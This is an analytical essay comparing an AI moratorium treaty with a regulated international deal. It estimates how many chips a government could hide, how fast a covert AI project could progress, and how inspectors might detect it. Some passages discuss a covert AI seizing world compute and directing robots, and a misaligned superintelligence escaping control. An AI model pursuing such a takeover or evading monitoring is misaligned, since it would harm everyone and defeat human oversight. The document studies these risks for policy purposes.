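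This reader expected a stock market crash but no huge effects outside the AI industry. That seems optimistic, because some of the processes used for AI chips also make smartphone chips. Another reader also wanted to shut down an older generation of lithography machines, and to buy back AI chips while the rest wore out. That would return chipmaking to roughly its 2005 level, and the reader admitted it would be much harder politically, since it would affect all computers.

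A member of the Plan A team replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better. Scher and colleagues considered the idea but decided against it because they doubted that giving governments more warning of a breach was clearly worth losing every service that runs on AI chips. Their fallback is a partial version in which governments that couldn't prevent smuggling could ban the production of new AI chips but let people use the old ones.

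One contributor to Plan A prefers the opposite combination, in which governments tightly restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue. He guesses this might gain 15 to 30 years. Frontier development would continue slowly, so this would be a regulated deal with very little compute, not a moratorium.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the headline suggests, the choice of traits determines whether the bill would ban existing systems as well as future ones. In November, Casar prioritized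 a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Either measure would bind only the United States. The US government could use such a law to carry out its side of a moratorium, but China would need its own.

### What would end it

The MIRI treaty has unlimited duration, and its text does not specify what would end it. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in their commentary but leave the details open. Alignment researchers might need a record of success over many years and a consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments might need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. They might also want ways to address unemployment and the concentration of power.

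Existing treaties are similarly vague about when they would end. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most instead cover what happens if a country wants to leave early. An AI moratorium has more need of such criteria because many people, including MIRI's researchers, want superintelligence eventually, while few hope to build biological weapons someday. A government that gave up large economic benefits would also want to know what conditions would end the moratorium.

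A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but companies could prepare to race on the day the restrictions ended, and lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure. Governments could appoint a council of experts instead, but Finke points out that they would have to agree on what to ask it. They might ask whether lifting the restrictions would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. A government more worried about unemployment, or more willing to take risks, could reject the answer. The council could instead publish a list of technical problems, and development would resume once researchers had solved them. That test is clearer, but someone has to know in advance which solutions would make AI safe.

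Finke recommends a moratorium of fixed length, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. During that period, a new organisation would work out the conditions for what follows. This postpones the hardest decision, but at least makes the organisation responsible for it.

Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, thinks the MIRI treaty has no good exit plan. His main complaint is that the treaty doesn't try to speed up practical safety research on current kinds of AI, and he thinks it would slow that research substantially. He would let development proceed on safety cases based on control, meaning precautions that should hold even if the AI is misaligned.

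Raymond Arnold generally favours a shutdown, though he works at Lightcone Infrastructure, whose staff helped produce Plan A. He answers that the treaty has as much of an exit plan as Plan A does, because it creates a governing body that can change the rules and approve credible safety cases once developers produce them. He thinks anything more specific would be false precision, since the people making the decision will know far more than anyone does now.

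The treaty's text supports Arnold on the mechanism. The council can amend the treaty by consensus, and the technical body can already permit training runs above the main limit for activities it considers safe. But whether anyone can produce a safety case for approval depends on which experiments the research ban allows, and Larsen's objection is strongest on that point.

Larsen also asked whether a body that began approving AI development would have recreated Plan A. In most respects it would, because once companies may train new frontier models again, the agreement is a regulated deal, even if the same officials run it under the same treaty. Arnold accepts much of this and thinks the two plans differ little except in what governments aim for once they have the race under control.

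Two differences could remain after the change. Scher and colleagues envisage a single monitored project, while Plan A spreads development across many companies. Scher and colleagues might also demand much stronger evidence than Larsen, who would accept a convincing case that people can control an AI they don't fully trust. A council that insisted on proven alignment could wait decades longer.

### Whether "everyone stop" is simpler

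Arnold's main practical argument for a moratorium is that governments would find it easier to agree on and police than a regulated deal. Under a regulated deal, officials have to distinguish safe training runs from unsafe ones, and sometimes between runs that differ only slightly in risk. Companies lobby them throughout, and the regulator may end up handing out favours. A ban on all large training runs requires much less judgement. He adds that both arrangements require locating and monitoring the world's chips, which is a huge political task, and that governments willing to do this might not find it much harder to go on to a halt.

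The argument is strong for training runs because inspectors can estimate whether a run used more than 10²⁴ operations, and governments that disagree about AI risk can still agree on the count.

Research is different, as Arnold acknowledges. Officials would have to decide whether a ban covered interpretability, which studies how trained models work internally, or agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. The MIRI treaty restricts methods that would "significantly increase" general capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed, and reasonable people will disagree about what those phrases mean.

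A reader of Plan A criticized its attempt to slow algorithmic progress by posing an awkward hypothetical case. An Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and the Indian regulator approves. Academics then notice that the AI also seems smarter, although the standard tests don't show it. Officials enforcing a moratorium would face the same problem, because they would have to decide whether the company had improved a product or advanced general AI.

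Officials enforcing a moratorium would have the advantage of being able to refuse an experiment whenever they were in doubt. Regulators who are supposed to keep frontier development moving can't do that very often. But an official who refuses every doubtful experiment will also refuse some that would have helped researchers understand whether an AI was safe.

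## How large and how fast a covert AI project could be

To gain anything from a covert project, a government would have to hide enough chips for useful research and make dangerous progress before anyone caught it. Its chances depend on how many chips it diverts, how likely someone is to detect the project each year, how fast research goes on those chips, and what algorithms or model weights it gets from outside.

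Suppose the project has *W* years of work left, measured at the pace of a leading company before the deal, and works *s* times more slowly than that company did. It then needs *W* × *s* years to finish, and outside help shortens this by reducing *W*. If the chance of detection is *d* each year, the chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − *d*)^(*W* × *s*). With *d* at 10%, a project that needs two years has an 81% chance of finishing unnoticed, and one that needs ten years has a 35% chance.

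The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project and mostly concern a covert Chinese project under Plan A. The team says its members had different intuitions about such projects while writing the plan and are still substantially uncertain.

### How many chips a government could hide

Alexander's estimate that 98.5% of chips would be found leaves 1.5% missing. The supplement on covert projects to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives a lower range, according to a reader's comment on the plan's follow-up research list. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The team's figures are consistent because this range is an 80% interval, so the team allows roughly one chance in ten that the true figure is higher.

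The two estimates measure different things. The 1.5% covers every chip investigators fail to locate, only some of which would be in a hostile government's data centre.

The same reader gives the team's median for a covert project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a team member adds that this is before any allowance for detection. In the storyline where China cheats, the project is smaller, at about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, according to a member of the AI Futures Project. The storyline's project is therefore 0.25% of the world total and the median project 0.75%, both within the quoted range.

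Even the smaller project would be very large by recent standards. xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, had about 200,000 chips. With 500,000 H100s running at perfect efficiency, a government could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in a little over two hours. The chips would cost $5 billion at about $10,000 per H100-equivalent, the price implied by Plan A's census threshold. The median project would have about three-quarters as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025.

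### Chip smuggling into China

The best evidence that chips can go missing in such numbers comes from smuggling. Epoch AI based its median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents on two estimates, one of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one of sales by dealers in China. The first started with indictments and press reports, which covered nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI scaled this up by assuming that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade, with a median of 25%, and got about 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each one probably sold, which gave about 700,000.

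The detection rate is the weak point because it rests partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. But the agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, and other analysts have reached similar totals. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median for the same two years is 466,000 physical chips. Its 660,000 figure is higher only because Epoch AI counts a newer chip as more than one H100.

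Public records show very little of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records and found universities and research institutions buying 56 restricted chips. It also found 50 diverted export shipments, worth about $13.4 million, over three years. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

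Chinese companies also rent restricted chips in other countries. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. A census would have to establish who uses a data centre as well as which country it is in.

Smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, twice the share that Alexander expects a census to miss. This comparison somewhat understates how well a census might work, because nobody was trying to hide the chips from the Chinese government. Reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, and dealers advertised openly enough for reporters to find dozens of them. The smuggling record is strong evidence that chips leave the supply chain in bulk even while the United States is trying to stop them, but much weaker evidence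 that a government could gather half a million of them and run them in secret for ten years.

### How fast research goes on hidden chips

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that cutting compute to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, reports the team's figure as about five. The slowdown is less than tenfold presumably because a project short of chips can drop its least useful experiments first.

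According to the team, a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. If each tenfold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of 5, a thirtyfold cut slows it by a factor of about 11 (5^1.48, since 30 is 10^1.48). A year's work at a leading company would therefore take the covert project about 11 years, with an 80% interval of 6 to 22 years. With the team's own factor of 6 instead of 5, it would take 14 years.

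This answers a reader who asked why the covert project in the cheating storyline should take more than ten years to do one year's work. By the reader's account, a world that kept racing would reach superintelligence in 2031, but the covert project reaches top-expert AI only in 2043 and superintelligence in 2044. The team member replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it. The 13 years from 2030 to 2043 are consistent with the sum above and with Alexander's report in *Introducing Plan A* that the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive strategic advantage.

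How long a covert project would take depends heavily on how many chips it hides. The table shows how long projects of other sizes would take. It assumes that the leading company has 15 million H100-equivalents, 30 times as many as the storyline's project, and that a project takes five or six times as long for each tenfold reduction in chips.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world compute | Shortfall against the company | Years to do one year's work |
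|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 75 times | 20–29 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 30 times | 11–14 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 10 times | 5–6 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 5.4 times | 3–4 |

On these assumptions, a median-sized project could finish by about 2036, so the world would be relying on detection to stop it. If the leading company instead had 45 million H100-equivalents, the factor of 30 would apply to the median project, which would need 11 to 14 years, and the storyline's project would need more than 20 years. The figure of 11 years therefore depends on the assumed sizes of the leading company and the hidden cluster.

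The ratio of compute to speed is also untested because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. The team says most of its uncertainty about the ratio comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

### Worn-out chips, new chips and borrowed ideas

This calculation assumes the project's number of chips stays fixed. One reader of Plan A thought that most AI chips break after about five years, which would badly hurt a project that couldn't replace them. If the 500,000-chip project lost 10% of its chips every year, the year's worth of work would take about 21 years instead of 11. If it doubled its chips at the start, the work would take under seven years. Inspectors at chip factories therefore still matter long after the first chip census, because they cut off a hidden project's supply of replacements.

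More importantly, the 11-year estimate leaves out published research, which a covert project could use instead of discovering everything itself. If that research covered half the remaining work, the 11 years would fall to about five and a half. Plan A's publication rule makes this easier. According to Davidson, the Consortium decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use only after they are published. A covert project could read about a banned algorithm and would have no reason to obey the ban.

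To limit such leaks, Davidson suggests better information security and a strong preference for algorithms that work only on very large clusters. Companies could also design their software and chips to work together, so that the best software would run very inefficiently on older, hidden hardware. Kokotajlo's team also hopes to encourage algorithms that need large clusters, but lists as an open question how much software progress would slow if governments limited only large experiments.

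Theft of model weights is a more serious worry than theft of algorithms because a covert project that stole a top-expert model would skip all the work of building one. In the story, the Consortium is soon confident that nobody can steal the weights, and it lets companies resume training in January 2030. The team says the date could slip, but the plan depends on the parties eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible.

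Without resorting to theft, a covert project could use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. The AI Futures Project wants better ways to limit how much capability a covert project could gain this way. The covert project could also try to use legal AIs as researchers, although the team thinks that monitoring the inference centres would make this very hard to hide.

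### Looking for undeclared chips

Inspectors would start with the chip factories. The United Nations (2025) puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced AI chips at about 90%. If inspectors know how many chips the manufacturers made, they can subtract those they have seen and those whose destruction they have confirmed. The remainder is an upper limit on the number of hidden chips.

For chips already in use, the subtraction can only be as accurate as the old records. Outsiders' data are very incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its public dataset covered 10–20% of the computing power in the world's AI clusters in early 2025, and only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Inspectors with access to the manufacturers' records would do much better, but they would still have to trace chips that had changed hands several times.

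Electricity demand is another clue to a covert project. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. At the same efficiency, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 750 megawatts. AI supercomputers have been getting more energy-efficient by a factor of 1.34 a year, so with chips from 2029 the figure might be closer to 230 megawatts. Either amount is hard to overlook. But many factories use that much power, so unexplained demand can help inspectors choose which sites to visit but can't prove on its own that a site is hiding an AI project.

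The chips might also report their location. Several American proposals would use location checks to enforce export controls. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government require chip owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some way of tracking advanced chips, such as inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips.

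The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia representatives saying in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

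Even if Nvidia can track its chips, tracking would mostly help with chips sold from now on. It might also work better against smugglers than against a government that controls the buildings, the network and the staff. If a chip stopped reporting, inspectors would know that something was wrong but not where to look.

People can also expose a covert project. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, and whistleblowers can come forward if they have protection and somewhere to go, though coming forward is a lot to ask of someone whose own government runs the project. The AI Futures Project has high hopes for reliable lie detectors and for audits in which AIs check a site for forbidden work without revealing its legitimate secrets. In its scenario, these make the parties very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Nobody has yet shown that either technology works well enough for a government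 to rely on it for its security.

No one has tried the whole system either. Governments have counted missiles and measured uranium stocks, but they have never run an international census of computer chips against someone determined to cheat. The 98.5% figure is therefore a forecast of how well the first attempt would go.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union is the most discouraging precedent. It helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but expanded its secret biological weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

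In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the following year, but Western scientists argued about the cause for more than a decade. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

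The accident shows how large the gap between suspicion and proof can be. The AI Futures Project's range for diverted chips allows for this gap, because it describes what China could acquire before the United States had *unambiguous* evidence. American officials might have strong suspicions much earlier and still fail to persuade their allies, or themselves, that the deal was over.

One reader of Plan A expected neither the United States nor China to attempt a covert project, because governments that signed such a strict agreement would be afraid of AI. Another reader replied that each would still gain from having an AI slightly more powerful than the agreement allowed. The Soviet case supports the second reader, because the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale even though it was one of the treaty's three official custodians.

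But the convention had no inspectors and required no declarations, and a biological laboratory doesn't need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips or a power station's output. These differences would make a hidden AI project easier to find. However, AIs would do much of the research, and a project with a few hundred staff has fewer potential defectors than one with tens of thousands, which might make it harder to find.

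It's hard to estimate a detection rate from one case. Pasechnik defected 14 years after the convention took effect, but even with a 10% chance of exposure every year, a secret would last that long about 23% of the time. The historical record also leaves out any programme that nobody has discovered, so an average based on known cases would understate how long secrets last.

### The chance of success

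The AI Futures Project estimates around a 10% chance that a covert project would reach top-expert AI undetected before 2040. The team thinks the deal itself is about five times as likely to collapse or decay badly by then. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes a passage from the cheating storyline that gives that scenario a less than 10% chance.

These figures are the chance that a project both stays hidden and works fast enough. If a project had a one-in-three chance of escaping detection, and a 30% chance of being fast enough if it did, its chance of doing both would be 10%. Someone who thinks the team is too optimistic about detection can therefore reach a different figure even if they agree with the team about compute. One participant in the discussion of Plan A thought espionage was more than 70% likely to expose a covert project, but was imagining a world that had dismantled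 its chip industry, where a large cluster would stand out more.

According to the storyline, the project would not be worth attempting with such poor odds. The reader who quoted it disagreed, arguing that China would benefit from signing the deal and cheating even if the project failed, because the deal would slow America down. The reader therefore considered the scenario much more likely than 10%.

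The reader is confusing the chance that China tries with the chance that it succeeds, but the point about incentives is fair. A government might accept a 10% chance of success if it expected only a diplomatic protest when caught. Such low odds would deter it only if exposure meant losing something it badly wants to keep, such as its legal data centres.

### If AI came to need far less compute

All the estimates are based on the assumption that a small cluster makes slow progress. One reader of Plan A thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and cites the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes as holding a similar view. Another reader estimates that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as one H100 chip. By that estimate, the median covert project could match the raw computing power of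 1.5 million brains, or several million if it used less precise arithmetic. Estimates of the brain's speed vary by orders of magnitude, but the brain does show that general intelligence can run on very little power.

A member of Kokotajlo's team replied that there have been few sudden improvements of this kind that also work with far less compute than the leading companies use. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. The team member would worry more if someone could explain why much more effort would go into finding one under Plan A.

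The Consortium's billions of top-expert AIs might find a much more efficient design while working on alignment. Inspectors would be watching the AIs, and regulators could forbid companies to use the design, but if it became public, a covert project would have it too. With so many new researchers, the historical rate of such discoveries is a poor guide to how often they would happen in that decade.

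Even a single breakthrough that fell short of matching the brain would be enough to make the estimate wrong. If a covert project found another advance as large as the transformer, and it worked on the project's own cluster, the effect would be like having seven times as many chips. The project's shortfall would drop from a factor of 30 to about 4.3, and a year's work would take under three years instead of 11.

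New hardware could cause similar problems. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog expects analog computing, which uses physical processes to calculate directly, to be between a million and ten billion times as efficient as present chips for some of the same functions. The commenter thinks these devices will start to catch on around 2030–35, and that a handheld one might then run today's best models on about 20 watts. This is an extrapolation from laboratory examples, and many devices that work in a laboratory never reach mass production. If it did happen, counting conventional chips would do little to show who could run a dangerous AI, and checking power bills would not help at all.

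### If the deal comes late

The 11-year estimate also depends on companies being a year from the dangerous threshold when the deal begins. If they were three months away, the same covert project would need about 2.7 years. With a 10% chance of detection each year, it would have about a 75% chance of finishing undetected. If companies were one month away, the project would need 11 months. Each month that companies spend racing before a deal therefore shortens a covert project by nearly a year.

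Kokotajlo's team accepts this. One member has said that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts deep into an intelligence explosion, for example after AI has fully automated coding. In the story, the deal starts about a year before that point, which the team thinks leaves a good margin. But Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research now falls before the story's deal begins. If his forecast is right and governments keep to the story's timetable, the margin will be gone by the time the deal starts.

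A late deal helps a covert project most in the country with the best models, because the project could start from those models. If the leaders were three months from the threshold, a country six months behind would have nine months' work to do, which would take about eight years on hidden chips. That might somewhat reassure American officials, but Chinese officials would have good reason to worry about an American project. Publishing the leaders' methods would reduce this difference by speeding up the Chinese project.

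## Whether a covert project is more dangerous under a deal or a moratorium

The same hidden cluster may matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what everyone else has by the time it succeeds. Supporters of a regulated deal can use this to argue that a moratorium makes hidden chips more dangerous:

1. A covert project would have about as much compute under a moratorium as under a deal.
2. The danger depends on how far the project's AI is ahead of the best declared AI.
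3. Declared AI improves under a deal and stands still under a moratorium.
4. So the same covert project is more dangerous under a moratorium.

When a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed dismantling the chip industry, Kokotajlo replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips wouldn't gain much strategic advantage under Plan A but might under a moratorium. In his example, it is 2040, the economy has recovered from the loss of the chip industry, and negotiators are still arguing about how to restart AI safely. The covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient since 2030. It is a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow a few years later. Kokotajlo added that he didn't find the comparison obvious either way.

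The example is plausible only if the chips are much more powerful than H100s. Under the assumptions used above for projects of different sizes, a project with 100,000 H100s would need 33 to 49 years to do one year of a leading company's work. But a chip made in 2029 may be several times as powerful as an H100. If each chip were equivalent to five H100s, the project would have 500,000 H100-equivalents, as in the AI Futures Project's cheating storyline, and would need 11 to 14 years.

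### Whether the project would have the same compute

A deal and a moratorium would start with the same chips in the same buildings, and both would begin with a search for them. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a covert project would have equal compute under either at the start. The smuggling that Epoch AI documented shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can disappear, but it happened without any agreement, so it can't show whether more would disappear under a deal or a moratorium.

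The two arrangements diverge over time. Under Plan A, the world's stock grows to 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, and diverting one part in 120,000 of it would give someone another 500,000. The stock would be about 300 times as large as in early 2029, so the share that inspectors miss would have to be 300 times smaller to keep the hidden amount constant. Inspectors might manage this, because tracking new chips from the factory is much easier than tracing old ones.

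A larger industry also makes a covert project harder to detect. If chips keep getting more energy-efficient at the recent rate, 60 billion H100-equivalents would draw at least six terawatts. A covert project still using chips from 2029 would draw about 1/28,000 of that. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes a partial remedy, which is to confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor. A large, unexplained power demand outside the zones would still look odd.

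A cheat might also use declared chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that, according to a footnote in the plan, someone could hide forbidden research in a monitored data centre's traffic. The commenter wanted the plan to estimate how much could go unnoticed. There would be so many declared chips that even a tiny fraction of them could be larger than the covert cluster.

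The hidden stock of chips is more likely to shrink under a moratorium. MIRI expects this in countries outside its treaty, because chips break down and become obsolete, and members would not sell them replacements. Another participant in the Plan A discussion gave social reasons for expecting it. People may come to see hiding chips as outrageous. New leaders or employees may have second thoughts, owners may be tempted to sell to a buy-back programme, and intelligence agencies would have more years to look. Most of this could also happen under a deal, but a covert project would then have a better chance of replacing the chips it lost.

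Whether a large AI site would look suspicious under a moratorium depends on the moratorium's terms. Both the MIRI treaty and Plan S let existing AI services continue, so a covert project could still pass for an ordinary data centre. It would be much harder to disguise in a world that had dismantled its chip industry and let most of the old chips wear out.

The assumption of equal compute therefore seems fair if the moratorium keeps chip factories, but biased in favor of the deal if the moratorium dismantles them. Nobody has measured any of this under an actual agreement.

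### What the project could take from declared research

Even with the same chips, a covert project would probably make faster progress under a deal, because other people would be doing research that it could use. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, estimates how much of the Consortium's algorithmic progress would leak under different rules:

- If companies publish nearly all their research, as Plan A recommends, about 67% leaks.
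- If researchers work inside a guarded boundary and only redacted reports come out, about 47% leaks, mostly because people go home with ideas in their heads.
- If researchers and auditors live on site and can't communicate with anyone outside, about 14% leaks.

The supplement calls these figures very rough and, because its authors are not security experts, invites people who are to make better ones. It also says there would be no new algorithms to leak under a shutdown, which is true only if the research ban works.

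Leaks under a deal would give a covert project better AI than it would have under a moratorium, but declared AI would still extend its lead as long as it gained more than it leaked. Suppose the Consortium makes its best AI 100 times as effective, with a factor of 10 from extra compute and a factor of 10 from better algorithms. If 67% of the algorithmic progress leaks, measured in powers of ten, the covert project's AI becomes 10^0.67, or about 4.7, times as effective, and declared AI's advantage over it still grows by a factor of 21. If 14% leaks, the covert project's AI becomes only 1.4 times as effective, and declared AI's advantage grows by a factor of 72.

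Published research might help a covert project more than these percentages suggest. A project with only a small cluster would struggle to tell which ideas will work at scale, but it could learn this from the Consortium's results. Plan A would also let any member of the public buy time in the training centres and run experiments on unfinished frontier models. Someone working for a covert project could test an idea there under an innocent pretext. The system would log the experiment publicly, but people might not recognise its purpose.

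A deal also creates advanced models worth stealing or copying, though the transparency supplement describes the theft of weights as not necessarily fatal. In its essay on American AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urged policymakers to disrupt Chinese laboratories' efforts to copy the best American models by distillation. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but if its accusation is right, developers are already trying to copy frontier models.

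It is harder to judge whether a deal or a moratorium would make recruitment easier for a covert project. Under a deal, many people would stay practised at building frontier AI, and a covert project could hire some of them. A moratorium would put many of the same people out of work, which could make them easier to recruit. MIRI worries that even a few who moved to a country outside its proposed treaty could make a programme there disproportionately capable, and it proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research. Their skills would become dated as the moratorium continued, while new people would keep learning to build frontier AI under a deal.

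### Power over rivals and loss of control

A covert project's government could use the AI to dominate other countries, or the project could build a misaligned superintelligence that nobody controls. The project's lead over others matters a great deal for domination but may matter little for loss of control.

If a government secretly built top-expert AI while everyone else was still using the models of 2030, it might outplan its rivals in war, espionage and weapons research. The same AI would give it much less of an advantage under Plan A in the late 2030s, when every large country would have equally capable AIs and far more of them. A hidden cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents would be competing with 60 billion.

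However, the reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry thought Plan A made domination easier in one respect. Under Plan A, someone who secretly built a smarter AI could use it to plan the capture of a few percent of the world's compute. The AI could then run on those chips and direct the robots and drones that the boom had already produced. Even 1% of the 2034 stock would be 1,200 times as large as the hidden cluster. In a world with few chips or robots, the cheater would have to build factories and an army first. Other countries could see this and bomb them, unless the AI could build weapons in a basement without any industry.

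A commenter on Davidson's Forethought critique of Plan A similarly compares the world's growing stock of chips to dry tinder. The commenter doubts that current AI is about to cause an intelligence explosion but thinks human researchers with access to so many chips might start one. If so, the world should worry most about the chips and the factories that make them.

A covert project under Plan A would still have to take the chips from governments that could destroy them remotely and had AIs at the level of top experts guarding them. Whether a somewhat smarter AI could do that is a matter of judgement. But the objection shows that a covert project's danger depends on what its AI could seize, as well as on how capable the best declared AI is.

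A strong declared frontier protects people less well against a misaligned superintelligence. MIRI argues that a single deployment anywhere would endanger everyone, even if most countries were careful. Plan A's containment measures would not hold a superintelligence. Billions of AIs at the level of top experts might help by finding the covert project early, repairing vulnerable software or preparing defences against biological weapons, but it would be rash to count on them to defeat a superintelligence that was already running.

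This kind of harm depends mostly on whether and when anyone builds the superintelligence, so leakage counts fully against the deal. The main point in the deal's favor is that companies would publish their alignment methods along with everything else. A covert project under a deal might finish sooner, but its engineers would know more about how to control what they built. That knowledge would help only if they used it, and people in a secret race might skip precautions that slowed them down.

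### One project under three arrangements

This comparison is an illustration, not a forecast. In each case, the same covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2030 and needs to do a year of a leading company's work to reach top-expert AI. Each tenfold cut in compute makes its research five times slower. Under the deal and under a moratorium that keeps chip factories, the project replaces chips as they fail. If governments dismantle the factories, it loses 10% of its chips each year. Under the deal, published research also spares the project a third of its work, at a steady rate between 2030 and 2035. This would happen if the Consortium's research covered half the work and two-thirds of that leaked in a usable form. The chance of detection is 10% a year in every case.

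| | Regulated deal | Moratorium, factories kept | Moratorium, factories dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best declared AI in 2030 | 2030 models | 2030 models | 2030 models |
| Best declared AI in 2035 | Top-expert AI | 2030 models | 2030 models |
| Best declared AI in early 2040 | Top-expert AI | 2030 models | 2030 models |
| Hidden H100-equivalents in 2035 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 295,000 |
| Hidden H100-equivalents in 2040 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 174,000 |
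| Project's work done by 2035 | 80% | 46% | 39% |
| Project's work done by 2040 | All of it | 93% | 66% |
| Project reaches top-expert AI | 2037 | About 2041 | About 2051 |
| Chance of getting there undetected | 47% | 32% | 10% |

Under the deal, the project finishes earliest but is then two years behind the Consortium. Under a moratorium with chip factories, it finishes about four years later and has the best AI in the world by a wide margin. If its government then moved the new AI onto its declared chips, the covert project would become an overt breakout. The argument about relative lead is most convincing in this case.

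Dismantling the factories pushes the date to about 2051, and this probably understates the benefit because a large cluster would be easier to notice by then. If the chance of detection were 20% a year instead of 10%, the project would have less than a 1% chance of finishing undetected. Kokotajlo is right that such a project could end up dangerously far ahead, but it would have to survive for two decades on chips it can't replace. This is much less reassuring for anyone who expects a breakthrough in algorithms to reduce the number of chips needed to a few hundred by then.

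The result least favorable to Plan A comes between 2037 and 2040. Premise 3 assumes that declared AI keeps improving, but the Consortium holds it at top-expert level from 2035. A covert project that reached that level in 2037 would have no reason to stop. In the AI Futures Project's storyline, the hidden project goes from top-expert AI to superintelligence in about a year. At that speed, this project would have superintelligence in 2038, before anyone else and possibly before anyone had solved alignment. The Consortium's AIs would no longer be better, so its protection would depend on having vastly more of them and on having found the project in time.

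The dates under the deal depend heavily on how much leaks to the covert project. If it could use none of the published research, it would reach top-expert AI in about 2041, as it would under a moratorium with chip factories. If it stole the Consortium's weights in 2035, it would have top-expert AI immediately. The AI Futures Project's storyline gives 2043, so the team would presumably regard 2037 as pessimistic. The order of the columns is more robust than the dates. If governments enforce the moratorium about as well as they would have enforced the deal, a project that can use other people's research and replace its chips will usually finish before one that can do neither.

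### Whether shared fear would prevent cheating

The danger from a covert project depends on whether any government would start one. The reader who expected fear of AI to hold back both the United States and China doubted that anyone else could hide 100,000 chips.

Another participant replied that fear affects only where governments set the limit. Each would still gain by exceeding it. Suppose there are two countries, and going slightly over the limit gives one of them an advantage worth 10 but creates an expected harm of 6 to each. The total harm of 12 exceeds the gain of 10, so both want the limit. But a country that cheats alone bears only 6 of that harm, so it comes out 4 ahead. If the expected harm to each country were 11, neither would take that step even in secret. However, countries that frightened would have agreed on a lower limit, and the first step past a lower limit is less dangerous.

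The reply works best if the risk rises gradually. If a government believed that a particular step would kill everyone, it would have no reason to take it, even in secret. But nobody knows which step that is, so a government could tell itself that it was only using up some of the safety margin in the MIRI treaty's limits.

Fear could also stop deterring governments later, when the temptation is greater. One participant in the Plan A discussion pointed out that a government needs more fear to refuse on its own to run a superintelligence than to sign an agreement under which both countries refuse. A government that signs expects its rival to hold back too, but once there is an efficient algorithm that either could run undetected, it has to hold back even though its rival may not. Another participant suggested that some governments might still do so because they had given their word, but that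 is a weak basis for a treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

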